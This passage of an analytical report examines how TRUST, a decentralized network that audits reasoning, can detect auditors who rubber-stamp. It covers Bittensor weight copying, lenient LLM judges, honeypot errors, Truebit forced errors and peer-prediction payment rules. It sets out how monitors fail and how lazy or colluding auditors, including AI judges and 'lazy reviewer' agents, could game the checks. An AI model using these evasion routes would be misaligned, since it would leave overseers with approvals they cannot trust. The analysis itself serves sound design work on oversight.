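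The test's sample also covered only 13,680 blocks, or about 46 hours, which is short for testing delays of up to a day. The median validator was an imperfect standard for honest work because some of the real validators in the sample may have been copying.

About six weeks later, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed an addition called liquid alpha. Bittensor pays validators partly through "bonds" that they build up with individual miners over time. Liquid alpha changes how fast each bond responds to new scores, so that validators who notice a change in a miner's performance early have a larger advantage over those who notice it late.

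In a small simulation with three validators and four miners, liquid alpha reduced the copier's share of earnings from 0.0071 to 0.0053 after a large change in one miner's performance. Opentensor describes this as a 33% reduction, but the drop is 25% of the original share. After a small change, the reduction was 6%, and from the eighth round onward liquid alpha helped the copier. With historical data, liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to make copying unattractive in eight subnets, including two where it fell from 15 units to 7. The results leave out subnets where neither measure made copying unattractive.

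A new version, Commit Reveal 3.0, launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. It is unclear how much it reduced copying. The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company's claim that copiers' advantage in returns is "now negligible", but the company gives no data and sells a service that avoids copiers. Lui and Sun measured pay and stake rather than copying, and their 6.7 million records, from March 2023 to February 2025, cover only about two months of the new version.

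Lui and Sun found that stake affects validators' pay more than agreement with the consensus does. In most subnets, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, compared with about 0.50 between agreement and reward. They suggest paying more for agreement, partly to discourage copying. This could easily backfire, because copiers are best at agreeing with the consensus.

Copying does less damage to a committee than rubber-stamping, because a copied vote still depends on someone's check. Suppose a five-person committee decides by majority, and each member who checks has a 30% error rate. If all five check independently, the committee approves 16% of flawed segments. If two members copy a third, that third member controls three votes, and the committee approves 30%. If the same two members approve everything instead, a flawed segment passes when any one of the other three makes a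 mistake, and the committee approves 66%.

Hiding votes stops copiers but not rubber-stampers. Bittensor's documentation acknowledges a similar limit. If the ranking of miners hardly changes, old scores are nearly as good as new ones, and "nothing can prevent weight copying". TRUST's auditors are always in this position, because the most common verdict is always "approve" and an auditor can predict it before voting starts. Secret voting might even push some copiers into rubber-stamping, as the next easiest way to avoid the work.

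### AI judges that rarely reject

Researchers often use one language model to judge another's output. A judge that approves nearly everything has the same effect on a committee as a rubber-stamper, even though it processes every segment and has no motive to avoid the work.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) measures approval of good and bad outputs separately. Several state-of-the-art models judged the validity of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the paper calls "agreeableness bias".

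TRUST assumes a 5% error rate for language models, which would be about right for these judges on valid outputs, but their error rate on invalid ones is at least 15 times as high. These rates come from judging feedback on student programs and may not carry over to TRUST, where auditors judge steps in an argument. They still show how misleading a single error rate can be.

The table shows how a committee of five such judges would perform if they erred independently and each accepted 96% of correct segments and rejected 25% of flawed ones, the limits of the reported ranges.

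| Rejections needed to fail a segment | Flawed segments approved | Correct segments approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three (simple majority) | 90% | 99.9% |
| Two (TRUST's four-of-five rule) | 63% | 98.5% |
| One | 24% | 82% |

A pool in which 74% of auditors were rubber-stampers and the rest had a 5% error rate would approve flawed segments just as often. The formula for the false approval rate uses only the chance that an auditor approves a flawed segment, whatever the reason.

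*Beyond Consensus* tested a "minority veto", which lets a minority of judges block an approval. This did better than a majority vote, as expected from the table, but its accuracy was still limited because the judges rejected so few bad outputs.

The paper's other remedy is to correct for the bias statistically, using a small set of outputs that people have labeled. If 80% of segments are valid, a judge with the rates above would approve 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 75% = 91.8% of segments. Someone who knew both rates could work backwards from 91.8% to the true 80%. The paper's regression method, which is more complex, estimated the share of valid outputs with an error of at most 1.2%, half that of the best group of judges. But it corrects only the total and doesn't identify which approved segments are flawed, which is what TRUST's customers need to know.

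An agreeable judge can also look good on the usual statistics. At b = 80%, the one in this example is 82% accurate, two points better than approving everything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they kept their overall approval rates but voted at random. For a rubber-stamper, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0 at any base rate. The agreeable judge has a kappa of 0.27. An honest auditor with a 30% error rate is 12 points less accurate than the judge but has a slightly higher kappa of 0.30.

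*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows a large gap between raw agreement and kappa for recent models. It covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers, including models released up to April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence of a good auditor. The gap doesn't prove that the judges approve too much, since kappa corrects for any kind of lopsided voting and the study's main findings concern agreement and consistency.

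Consistency is no better as evidence of checking, since an auditor who approves everything would score perfectly on a repeat test. Two judges in the study gave nearly the same verdicts when tested again (a reliability above 0.95), yet the order in which the answers appeared strongly affected those verdicts.

Not every automated judge leans towards approval. LeanPRM's verifier often flagged an earlier step than the one ProcessBench's annotators had marked. A network would have to measure each model's bias on the kind of segments it audits.

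Penalties might lead a model's owner to choose a better model, though they can't make the model itself more careful. TRUST's example settings give owners little incentive to switch. At b = 80%, running the agreeable judge earns only about 0.15 more per segment than approving everything, out of a reward of 6. If the model costs more than that to run, its owner would earn more by approving everything without running it, and the committee would approve only somewhat more errors than before.

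### People and rare targets

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying to find them. Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which someone looks at a series of images and reports whether each one contains a target. The experimenter controls the prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a target.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors found that when they lowered the prevalence of targets in a search task from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage scans, and signs of cancer in mammograms and skin images.

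Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport security officers were also susceptible to it, and describes it as hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or less. It also gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those two figures don't measure the effect of rarity alone, since the professionals' targets may also be harder to see.

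In the earlier sections, honest auditors had the same error rate no matter how common flaws were. If auditors resemble people searching for rare targets, they would miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer. With Wolfe's figures, and assuming independent mistakes, a five-person committee with no rubber-stampers, deciding by simple majority, would approve 0.3% of flawed segments when half of all segments are flawed, and 16% when only 1% are.

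The change would barely affect an accuracy score. When 1% of segments are flawed, an auditor who misses 30% of the flawed ones instead of 7% loses less than a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy.

The reason people miss rare targets matters for how a network might respond. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence with 60 participants, and attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. If the same is true of auditing, careful auditors and rubber-stampers are not sharply distinct, because a bored auditor may read some segments properly and only glance at others.

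Wolfe and co-authors later tried seven simple remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts with many targets and tell people how they had done, but this also caused more false alarms. The failure of paired searching suggests that committees may not help much either, although two people who search together are less independent than auditors who vote separately.

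Money may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets had the same reward, but how often a target appeared affected their performance more than its reward did.

All of these experiments use images, and finding a flaw in an argument is a different task. An auditor has to follow a segment to judge it, which might hold attention better than scanning a picture or might tire people sooner. Under TRUST's assumed base rates, 15–30% of segments are flawed, so its auditors would see errors far more often than people did in the 1% condition. The effect is likely to be weaker at those rates, and to become serious mainly if models improve until only a few percent of segments are wrong.

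## Planting known errors to test auditors

The flawed segments in an ordinary audit aren't known in advance, but the network can insert segments that are known to be wrong, called planted errors or honeypots. A rubber-stamper approves all of them and an honest auditor rejects most, so a few votes on them can distinguish the two even when their overall accuracy is the same.

### Three levels of difficulty

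In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed planting known errors at three levels of difficulty. Obvious errors are arithmetic contradictions, and subtle ones are flipped signs, off-by-one counts and mixed-up units. Specialist errors, such as a misapplied statute or a drug recommendation that ignores a contraindication, take professional knowledge to spot. The network would compare each auditor's approval rates across the levels. An honest auditor's rate should vary with difficulty, while a rubber-stamper's stays high and nearly constant.

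Huang and colleagues don't say what approval rates they expect, so the miss rates in the table below are invented. They average 30% to match the paper's error rate for human auditors. The third column shows how many misses in a row it takes to raise the odds that an auditor is a rubber-stamper from even to at least 99 to 1.

| Planted error | Honest auditor misses | Misses in a row needed | Chance that an honest auditor misses that many |
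|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 5% | 2 | 0.25% |
| Subtle | 30% | 4 | 0.8% |
| Specialist | 55% | 8 | 0.8% |

Planting obvious errors is the quickest way to find auditors who read nothing, but auditors who only skim will catch them. Human auditors would also rarely see simple arithmetic errors in ordinary work, because TRUST sends simple arithmetic to programs. Finding auditors who skim requires planting more errors, both subtle ones and ones that take specialist knowledge to catch.

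Comparing approval rates across difficulty levels is mainly useful for finding auditors who reject at random, because their rates stay constant. Someone who rejects a random 70% of segments catches 70% of planted errors, the same as the honest auditor, but catches hard ones as often as easy ones. Looking for a constant rate doesn't identify a skimmer who catches only the obvious errors, since the skimmer's approval rate varies with difficulty even more than an honest auditor's does.

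Huang and colleagues write that honest auditors approve segments less often as the segments become more complex. That is plausible for ordinary segments, since harder ones contain more errors. But honest auditors should approve planted errors more often as difficulty rises, because people miss hard errors more often.

Approval rates can help identify rubber-stamp auditors even if the network plants no errors. If 80% of segments are correct, an honest auditor with a 30% error rate approves 62% of segments, and one with a 5% error rate approves 77%. Even the more careful auditor has only a 0.5% chance of approving 20 segments in a row, so an unbroken record of approvals soon looks suspicious.

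A rubber-stamper could avoid suspicion by rejecting some segments at random, but this would reduce its pay. Lowering its approval rate to 62% would cut its accuracy from 80% to 57%. With the reward and penalty from TRUST's worked example, its pay would fall from 4.38 to 2.31 per segment, well below the honest auditor's 3.50. Matching the careful auditor's 77% approval rate would leave it with 3.16.

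This check stops working as models improve. At a base rate of 99%, the careful auditor approves 94% of segments and has a 30% chance of approving 20 in a row.

### From "potential solution" to part of the protocol

In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues call planted errors "a potential solution", but their main experiments don't test them. A natural place to do so would have been the experiment in which fifteen computer science PhD students audited solutions to ten school-level maths problems, alongside language models and programs. The reported F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of targets found, was 0.89 for TRUST and 0.77 for people working without it. Huang and colleagues don't report how often each student approved a flawed step, or whether harder errors got more approvals.

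In the 2026 version, Huang and colleagues drop the discussion of free-riders, along with the three levels and the comparison of approval rates. Planted errors are now a routine part of the protocol, whose final phase pays auditors or slashes their stakes based on their performance and "honeypot validation". The paper doesn't specify how often to plant errors or the penalty for missing one, and it reports no test of the method. Its outline of the network's core software has functions for assigning auditors, collecting votes and slashing stakes, but none for registering a planted segment or its answer.

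The new discussion section mentions planted errors once, noting that they provide "statistical quality assurance" but can't guarantee that any particular audit is correct. This limitation remains even if planting works perfectly, since an auditor who catches 95% of errors still misses one in twenty.

### The "negligent" label

The 2026 version does have a label for reviewers who let bad work through, but it is for AI agents whose work the network audits. Huang and colleagues represent a team of agents as a graph, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. The audit works through the graph from start to finish and gives each agent one of four labels:

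| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The output passes every check |
| Invalid root | The output is wrong although the inputs were sound |
| Invalid cascade | The output is wrong and so was something it relied on |
| Negligent | A reviewer approved invalid work |

Huang and colleagues call the last type a "lazy reviewer" that the network penalizes, but they don't say by how much. The network also discards the reviewer's output and everything that depends on it, then reruns that part of the work.

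The published procedure would probably miss many such reviewers. It applies the negligent label only if the reviewer's own output scores at least 0.8 out of 1 for validity. A reviewer that approves wrong work has presumably written a wrong review, which should score below 0.8. The procedure then applies the label "invalid cascade" instead, which treats the failure as inherited from another agent.

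Extending the "negligent" label to TRUST's own auditors would also require the network to know that the work they approved was invalid. If a committee of rubber-stampers approves a flawed segment, the network records the work as valid and no auditor as negligent. Planted errors would fix this, because the network already knows the right answer. But a single miss wouldn't justify the label, since an honest auditor with a 30% error rate would miss about three in ten planted errors.

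### Catching a rubber-stamper

Suppose the network plants errors in 5% of segments and expels any auditor who approves four planted errors in a row. A rubber-stamper always misses the first four, while an honest auditor with a 30% error rate misses them all with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

An auditor encounters four planted errors in 80 segments on average. At b = 80%, a rubber-stamper earns 4.38 per segment, or about 350 in total, before the network expels it (about 320 if the network scores the planted segments like any others). To make rubber-stamping unprofitable, the network therefore has to confiscate a stake of more than about 350. Planting errors in 10% of segments would halve both the time to expulsion and the required stake.

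This takes longer than the 33 votes in the earlier calculation. But planted errors also work when honest auditors are wrong 30% of the time, and the network needs correct answers only for the segments it planted.

If half of all auditors are rubber-stampers, four misses in a row are enough to be 99% sure that an auditor is one. If only one in ten is, the same confidence requires six misses in a row, which takes about 120 segments and lets the rubber-stamper earn about 525.

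Honest auditors also face the test repeatedly. An auditor who misses 30% of planted errors will miss four in a row about once every 175 planted errors, or once every 3,500 segments. At 60 segments an hour, that auditor would be expelled after about 58 hours of work. If the rule required eight misses in a row, the average honest auditor would last about three and a half years of full-time work. But a rubber-stamper would then last for 160 segments and earn about 700, so the stake would have to double too.

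### Making rubber-stamping unprofitable

Instead of expelling auditors, the network could charge an extra penalty, F, each time one approves a planted error. If 5% of segments contain planted errors, a rubber-stamper pays F on 5% of segments, and an honest auditor with a 30% error rate pays it on 1.5%. The difference has to outweigh the rubber-stamper's lead of 0.88 per segment and the cost of checking, c:

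0.05 × 0.70 × F > 0.88 + c

F > 25 + 29c (approximately)

If checking were free, a penalty of about 25 would be enough, roughly three times the ordinary penalty of 8. If a check costs 2, the penalty has to be about 82.

Unlike a larger ordinary penalty, the extra penalty works because it applies only to flawed segments, which the rubber-stamper always gets wrong.

Without an extra penalty, planted errors can still help by making flawed segments more common. If the network plants a share h of all segments, a rubber-stamper's accuracy falls from b to b × (1 − h). At b = 80%, it falls below the honest auditor's 70% only when h exceeds 12.5%. Above that share, honest auditors are more accurate than rubber-stampers, but not necessarily by enough to cover the cost of checking. If a check costs 2, the network would have to plant errors in about 39% of segments before checking paid better than approving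 everything.

The table shows how these requirements grow with the base rate, for an honest auditor with a 30% error rate.

| Base rate | Share of segments planted, no extra penalty, free checks | Extra penalty, 5% planted, free checks | Extra penalty, 5% planted, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0 | 57 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25 | 82 |
| 90% | 22.2% | 49 | 106 |
| 95% | 26.3% | 60 | 117 |
| 99% | 29.3% | 69 | 126 |

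The extra penalty needed levels off as models improve. Even if every real segment were correct, an extra penalty of about 71 + 29c would be enough. This is the main advantage of planted errors, because without them no payment could make checking worthwhile when every segment is correct (the verifier's dilemma).

The planting rate and the penalty affect average payoffs only through their product. Planting errors in 1% of segments would work as well as 5% if the penalty were five times as large. Honest auditors would then face rarer but much bigger losses, and would need a larger stake to cover them.

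Honest auditing must also be profitable. At b = 80% and c = 2, a penalty of 82 costs an honest auditor 1.23 per segment on average, which leaves a profit of only 0.27 after the cost of the check. If checking costs more than about 2.2, any penalty that deters rubber-stamping also makes honest auditing unprofitable, whatever the planting rate. The network would then have to pay more per segment.

Careful auditors are much easier to keep. With a 5% error rate, a careful auditor already earns 1.23 more per segment than a rubber-stamper, before the cost of checking. If a check costs 2, an extra penalty of about 16 is enough to keep them.

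All these figures assume that the network scores ordinary votes against the truth. If it scores them against the consensus instead, and everyone else on the committee approves everything, an honest auditor with a 30% error rate matches the consensus on only 62% of ordinary segments, while a rubber-stamper always matches it. The extra penalty then has to be about 92 + 29c. So planted errors can stop auditors from rubber-stamping just because everyone else does, provided that the network scores the planted segments against the known answer and sets the penalty high enough for the worst case.

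A bonus for each planted error caught would have the same effect on the choice between checking and not checking, and honest auditors wouldn't lose money on errors they miss. But it would also reward auditors who reject everything, because they catch every planted error. At b = 80% and c = 2, a bonus of 82 turns their loss of 1.62 per segment into a profit of 2.50. The network could prevent this by paying the bonus only to auditors who identify the error in the segment.

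### Truebit's forced errors

Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations from a blockchain, relies on bonuses of this kind. It grew out of work on the verifier's dilemma in Ethereum. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, had proposed a game in which a prover submits an answer, a challenger disputes it, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

In one example, the prover multiplies two large tables of numbers. A challenger points to one wrong entry and lists the running totals that lead to the correct value. To defend the answer, the prover has to find a false step in that list. The network then checks only that step, which takes very little computation.

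As with opML, somebody still has to look for the error. Jain and colleagues assume that, for each answer, at least one participant can check it and is "sufficiently non-lazy" to do so, or that a fixed share of participants will each check a part.

Truebit, described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), gives verifiers a reason to check answers by occasionally ordering the participant doing a computation to submit a wrong one. These forced errors occur in one task in a thousand on average, and verifiers can't predict when. A verifier who reports one wins a jackpot. Rewards for finding genuine errors can be modest because the design doesn't depend on them.

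The jackpot has to cover all the checks that find nothing. If a check costs 1 and one task in a thousand contains a forced error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000. The paper says the jackpot should be at least the fair pay for a task "times the forced error rate", but this makes sense only if the rate is expressed as 1,000 rather than 1/1,000. The size of the jackpot therefore limits how large a task Truebit can handle. With the same error rate and a jackpot of 50,000, verifiers would lose money on any task that costs more than 50 to check.

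Such rare payouts make a verifier's income very uneven. After 1,000 checks, a verifier has a 37% chance of having met no forced errors, and after 3,000 checks the chance is still 5%. Truebit's rate would also be too low for TRUST. A rubber-stamper would see four planted errors in about 4,000 segments and would have earned about 17,500 by then. The extra penalty or bonus would have to be about 1,250 + 1,430c.

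*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing forced errors and jackpots with a "proof of independent execution". Each solver submits a fingerprint of the computer's state at every step, mixed with a secret, and reveals one randomly chosen piece of it. Someone who copied the answer wouldn't have the intermediate states. If the solvers' answers differ, a dispute begins.

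A similar proof might show that the owner of a language-model auditor had run the model, at least if the network could reproduce the run exactly. It wouldn't show that the model was good at finding errors, so the judges that accept most bad feedback would pass. It wouldn't help with human auditors, because reading a segment leaves no comparable record.

### Harmless flags

Zhao and colleagues study verifiers who check whether a prover has trained a neural network honestly. The simplest way to test these verifiers would be to mix fake training records into the queue, but the paper rejects this for two reasons and plants something other than errors. A convincing fake takes a lot of computation, because somebody has to do most of the training properly. A fake made with little computation is wrong at every stage, so a verifier could detect it by checking one stage and would have no reason to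 check the rest.

A fake stage in a real training run could also spoil everything that comes after it, so they have the prover plant harmless "flags" instead. Training uses random numbers, for example to choose the order of the data. The prover uses the standard random numbers for most stages and one of two alternative sets for the flagged ones. The training is still valid, and the prover commits in advance to which stages are flagged and how.

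A verifier reruns a stage with the standard random numbers. If the result doesn't match, the verifier tries one of the alternative sets. If that set produces a match, it identifies the type of flag. If not, the verifier reports the other type.

With only one type of flag, a verifier whose first rerun failed could report a flag without doing more work, and a faked stage would look just like a flagged one. With two types, a verifier who guesses is wrong half the time, and the penalty for a wrong report is up to twice the reward for a right one.

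In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, 20% of the stages are flagged. Five stages then contain one flag on average and take six runs to check, so the reward for a flag must exceed the cost of six runs. Their formula for the verifier's earnings implies 5.5 because it counts only half of the second run that each flag requires. Their design rule sets the reward at 11 runs or more, well above both figures. If a run costs 1 and a flag pays 11, an honest verifier makes about 1 per stage, and one who reports every stage as normal loses 4.4.

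Zhao and colleagues prove that checking is then profitable and laziness isn't, even if no prover ever cheats. With these settings, the guarantee holds if at most about 3% of provers are dishonest. More flags would raise that limit but require more reruns.

A dishonest prover can exploit flags by declaring a faked stage to be one. Verifiers who rerun the stage will find no match on their second attempt and will report one type or the other at random, so a majority of five honest verifiers exposes the fake only half the time. If one of the five colludes with the prover, the chance falls to 5/16, and if two do, to 1/8. To get the same protection as with five honest verifiers, verifiers then have to check 60% more stages in the first case and 300% more in the second.

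The experiments ran on one computer, with five verifiers per task. They tested whether provers could get false training records past the checks, but not whether people would check more if a network paid them to find flags.

TRUST could borrow the idea of asking auditors for more than a yes or no. For instance, a planted segment might contain one of two harmless markers, and auditors would have to report which one they saw. This would show that they had looked at the segment, though someone could find a marker without following the argument.

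### Known answers in crowdsourcing

Companies that pay large numbers of people to label data have long mixed in questions with known answers. The screening test for PRM800K's labellers is one example. Such a test would catch rubber-stampers only if it contained enough flawed items. If 80% of the items were correct, someone who approved everything would pass.

In the 2026 version of TRUST, Huang and colleagues include known-answer items in a proposed marketplace for labels. Three to five people label each item independently, and each label gets a quality score:

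quality = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × honeypot + w₃ × consistency + w₄ × expertise

Agreement measures how well the annotators agree with one another, and consistency compares a label with the annotator's past pattern. The honeypot term measures performance on items with known answers, and expertise reflects the annotator's credentials.

Huang and colleagues don't give the weights, which matter a great deal. An annotator who marks every item "safe" is perfectly consistent, and usually agrees with the others if most items are safe. Only the honeypot term reliably counts against this annotator, if enough of the known items are unsafe. If that term's weight, w₂, is small, the annotator could still get a high score.

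The nearest evidence on whether known-answer items make annotators more careful comes from visual search, where Wolfe and co-authors found that bursts of frequent targets improved detection but caused more false alarms. Planted errors might affect honest auditors in the same way. If 99% of segments are good, planting errors in 5% of segments raises the flawed share from 1% to about 6%. Auditors who knew that missed errors carried a large penalty might well reject more good segments too.

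### What planted errors can't measure

The more closely planted errors resemble real ones, the better they measure how well auditors perform. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, if the network planted only easy ones, its estimate of the share of flawed segments that honest committees approve would be 0.9%, when the true figure is 25%.

Some errors, such as the skipped rule in TRUST's medical example, can't be planted in a single segment. A planted segment also can't test whether auditors catch errors that span several segments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may miss these when each segment looks valid by itself.

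Auditors can sometimes recognize planted items, in which case the results overstate how carefully they check everything else.

Hard planted errors can also lead the network to punish honest auditors. A doctor who audits honestly and competently may still miss a mistake about a drug from another specialty. If honest auditors miss 80% of such errors, each has a 41% chance of missing four in a row. The network could allow for this by comparing auditors with others who saw the same planted error, and giving little weight to a miss that nearly everybody made. But this comparison can mislead if many of the others are rubber-stampers.

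Some of the network's planted errors may also be mislabeled. Suppose a tenth of them are actually correct, which is about the rate of mistakes found in the manual check of automatic step labels. An honest auditor with a 30% error rate would then approve 34% of them, and the chance of approving four in a row would rise from 0.8% to 1.3%. The network would penalize some auditors for correct votes.

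If planted segments make up 5% of the total, the system has to pay for about 5.3% more votes. In TRUST, auditors receive 70% of customers' fees and a central treasury receives 15%. If the treasury paid for the extra votes at the normal rate, it would spend about a quarter of its income on them. Each planted error tests a whole committee, so 800 errors would give 1,000 auditors four tests each. However, someone has to write the errors, and those in specialist subjects need experts, whose time is expensive.

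A network without a central authority also has to decide who writes the planted errors and keeps the answers. Whoever does this could sell the answers or use them when working as an auditor. In Truebit and in the scheme by Zhao and colleagues, the participant whose work is under review does this job. This is possible because a computer can settle any dispute about whether the work was correct.

TRUST has a mechanism that might help keep planted errors secret, although Huang and colleagues propose it for ranking AI models. Sponsors submit encrypted test questions, which stay hidden until the evaluation ends, and publish a fingerprint of them that prevents anyone from changing them later. Sponsors also put up a stake that they lose if the questions are poor. People who plant errors could do the same with their segments and answers.

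But someone has to judge whether a planted error was a poor one. If an auditor says the segment was correct and the author says it wasn't, TRUST would presumably refer the dispute to human experts, who already handle appeals. Those experts are auditors too, with an assumed error rate of 30%, and some of them may be rubber-stampers.

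## Payment rules that reward checking

TRUST's flat reward pays as much for a correct approval as for a correct rejection. Since most segments are correct, an auditor can earn most of the available money by approving every segment. If the flawed segments are later identified (for example, because the network planted the errors itself), the network can pay more for correct rejections.

### Paying more for the rarer verdict

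One rule pays 0.5 / b for a correct approval and 0.5 / (1 − b) for a correct rejection, where b is the share of segments that should be approved. At b = 80%, those payments are 0.625 and 2.5. A rubber-stamper earns 0.625 on four segments out of five, for an average of 0.5 per segment. An honest auditor with a 30% error rate earns 70% of the available rewards of each kind and averages 0.7. These averages equal balanced accuracy, so tossing a coin or rejecting everything also earns 0.5.

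If the network multiplies these rewards by 6, a perfect auditor earns 6 per segment. The honest auditor earns 1.2 more than the rubber-stamper, and an auditor with a 5% error rate earns 2.7 more. Under TRUST's own rule, the honest auditor earned 0.88 less than the rubber-stamper, and the auditor with a 5% error rate earned 1.23 more. The new margins are the same at every base rate, so they don't shrink as models improve.

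The weights also reward auditors for acting on the result of a check. A segment that looks wrong to the auditor with a 30% error rate has only a 37% chance of being flawed, so under flat pay, approving it anyway paid more on average. With the weights (before multiplying by 6), rejecting it earns an average of 0.92, compared with 0.39 for approving it.

These weights depend on knowing the base rate, b. If the network sets them for b = 80% and the true rate is 90%, an auditor who approves everything earns 0.563 and an honest auditor earns 0.569, a difference too small to pay for much checking. If the network sets them for 90% and the true rate is 80%, an auditor who rejects everything earns 1.00 and an honest auditor earns 1.01. Published estimates of the base rate differ by more than these 10 percentage points.

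Many designers would probably skip the weights and add a bonus for catching errors. Like the bonus for planted errors, this can reward auditors who reject everything. The table assumes b = 80%, a reward of 6 for a correct approval, no penalties and no cost of checking.

| Pay for a correct rejection | Approve everything | Reject everything | Check honestly (ε = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.80 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
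| 24 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 6.72 |
| 60 | 4.80 | 12.00 | 11.76 |

If a correct rejection pays 60, an auditor who rejects everything unread earns more than an honest one, because wrong rejections carry no penalty. If it pays 24, four times the pay for an approval, rejecting everything unread earns the same as approving everything unread, and an honest check is worth making as long as it costs no more than 1.92. This payment again follows the inverse-frequency ratio, and any other amount would lower that limit.

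Even the right ratio makes auditors quick to reject. An auditor paid this way earns most by rejecting any segment with an above-average chance of being flawed, which at b = 99% means any chance above 1%. The auditor with a 30% error rate would then reject more than 40 good segments for every flawed one. The network could keep the ratio at four to one as models improve, so that auditors reject only when the risk is at least 20%. But at b = 99%, rubber-stamping would then pay better than checking, even for an auditor with a 5% error rate.

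### Paying for agreement beyond chance

For most segments, the network never has a verified answer to compare an auditor's report against. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for this situation that base an auditor's pay on how their report compares with other people's.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced a method of this kind in 2005. As Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, it turns each report into a forecast of what another person will report and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose all auditors are honest with a 30% error rate, and b = 80%. A second auditor then has a 45% chance of rejecting a segment if the first rejected it, and a 34% chance if the first approved it. The network scores the forecast implied by the first auditor's vote, using a formula that pays most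 on average when the forecast matches the true probability. An auditor who expects others to be honest therefore does best by voting honestly.

The network has to know b and ε to calculate these forecasts. Later methods avoid this by comparing votes on many segments. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one in 2013 for reports with two possible values, and Victor Shnayder and co-authors extended it to more values in 2016. For two auditors, the rule is

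pay = (1 if they agree on the same segment) − (1 if their votes on two different segments agree)

The second term estimates how often the two auditors would agree by chance. Shnayder and co-authors calculate it from how often each auditor gives each verdict on segments the other didn't see. The average payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, the agreement statistic from the discussion of AI judges.

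A rubber-stamper approves both segments, so its votes match the peer's equally often in the two comparisons and its average pay is zero. An auditor who rejects everything, tosses a coin, or votes in any other way that doesn't depend on the segment also earns zero on average.

Two honest auditors with a 30% error rate agree on the same segment when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Each approves 62% of segments, so on different segments they agree 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time. The difference is their average pay, 0.051. In general, honest auditors earn

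2b(1 − b)(1 − 2ε)²

Here 1 − 2ε is the gap between how often an honest auditor approves correct segments and how often they approve flawed ones. It is squared because it appears once for each auditor. The pay is 0.259 at b = 80% with a 5% error rate, and 0.015 at b = 95% with a 30% error rate.

The network has to multiply these amounts so that they cover the cost of checking. The table shows the smallest multiplier that covers a check costing 1 when all other auditors are honest.

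| Base rate | Honest, 5% error rate | Honest, 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.9 | 15 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 20 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 35 |
| 95% | 13 | 66 |
| 99% | 62 | 316 |

If a check costs 2, the auditor with a 30% error rate needs a multiplier of about 39 at b = 80% and 631 at b = 99%. At b = 80%, the pay for a single segment then ranges from −39 to +39 and averages 2. Whatever the multiplier, this auditor would need about 750 such segments to be 98% sure that its total pay is positive. If the network knew each auditor's voting frequencies exactly, about 370 would be enough.

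Rubber-stampers also reduce honest auditors' pay. An honest vote agrees with a rubber-stamper's exactly as often as chance predicts, so if a share φ of auditors rubber-stamp, honest pay falls by the same share. If everyone else approves everything, an honest auditor earns nothing and still pays for the check. Nobody then has a reason to start checking, although a lone dissenter isn't also penalized, as they would be under consensus scoring.

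### When auditors agree for the wrong reasons

The rule pays for any agreement beyond chance, even if it has nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning. Suppose auditors approve segments with an even number of characters and reject the rest. They agree on every segment but would agree on only half by chance, so each earns 0.5 per segment. That is nearly ten times what honest auditors with a 30% error rate earn, and counting characters takes almost no effort.

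Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every "universal" rule, meaning one that works for any three or more people without prior knowledge of how their observations are distributed. In their main example, students grade one another's essays, and a quick glance reveals length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. A universal rule can't identify which kind of observation people are reporting. Of any two kinds that it can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. In a setting where that one is the quick glance and the other is the careful reading, everyone does at least as well by reporting the glance. If careful reading also takes more effort, everyone does strictly better by reporting the glance.

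The proof shows that such settings exist for every universal rule, but not how common they are. Evidence on whether people find these shortcuts is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

Auditors who run the same AI model can agree without colluding. If the model gives the same answer every time, its copies always agree, even when they are wrong. With a 30% error rate at b = 80%, each copy would earn 0.47 per segment when paired with another, compared with 0.051 for auditors whose mistakes are independent. The agreeable judges discussed earlier, which rarely reject anything, would earn 0.15 as identical copies. If their mistakes were independent, they would earn only 0.014, which is roughly appropriate for such judges.

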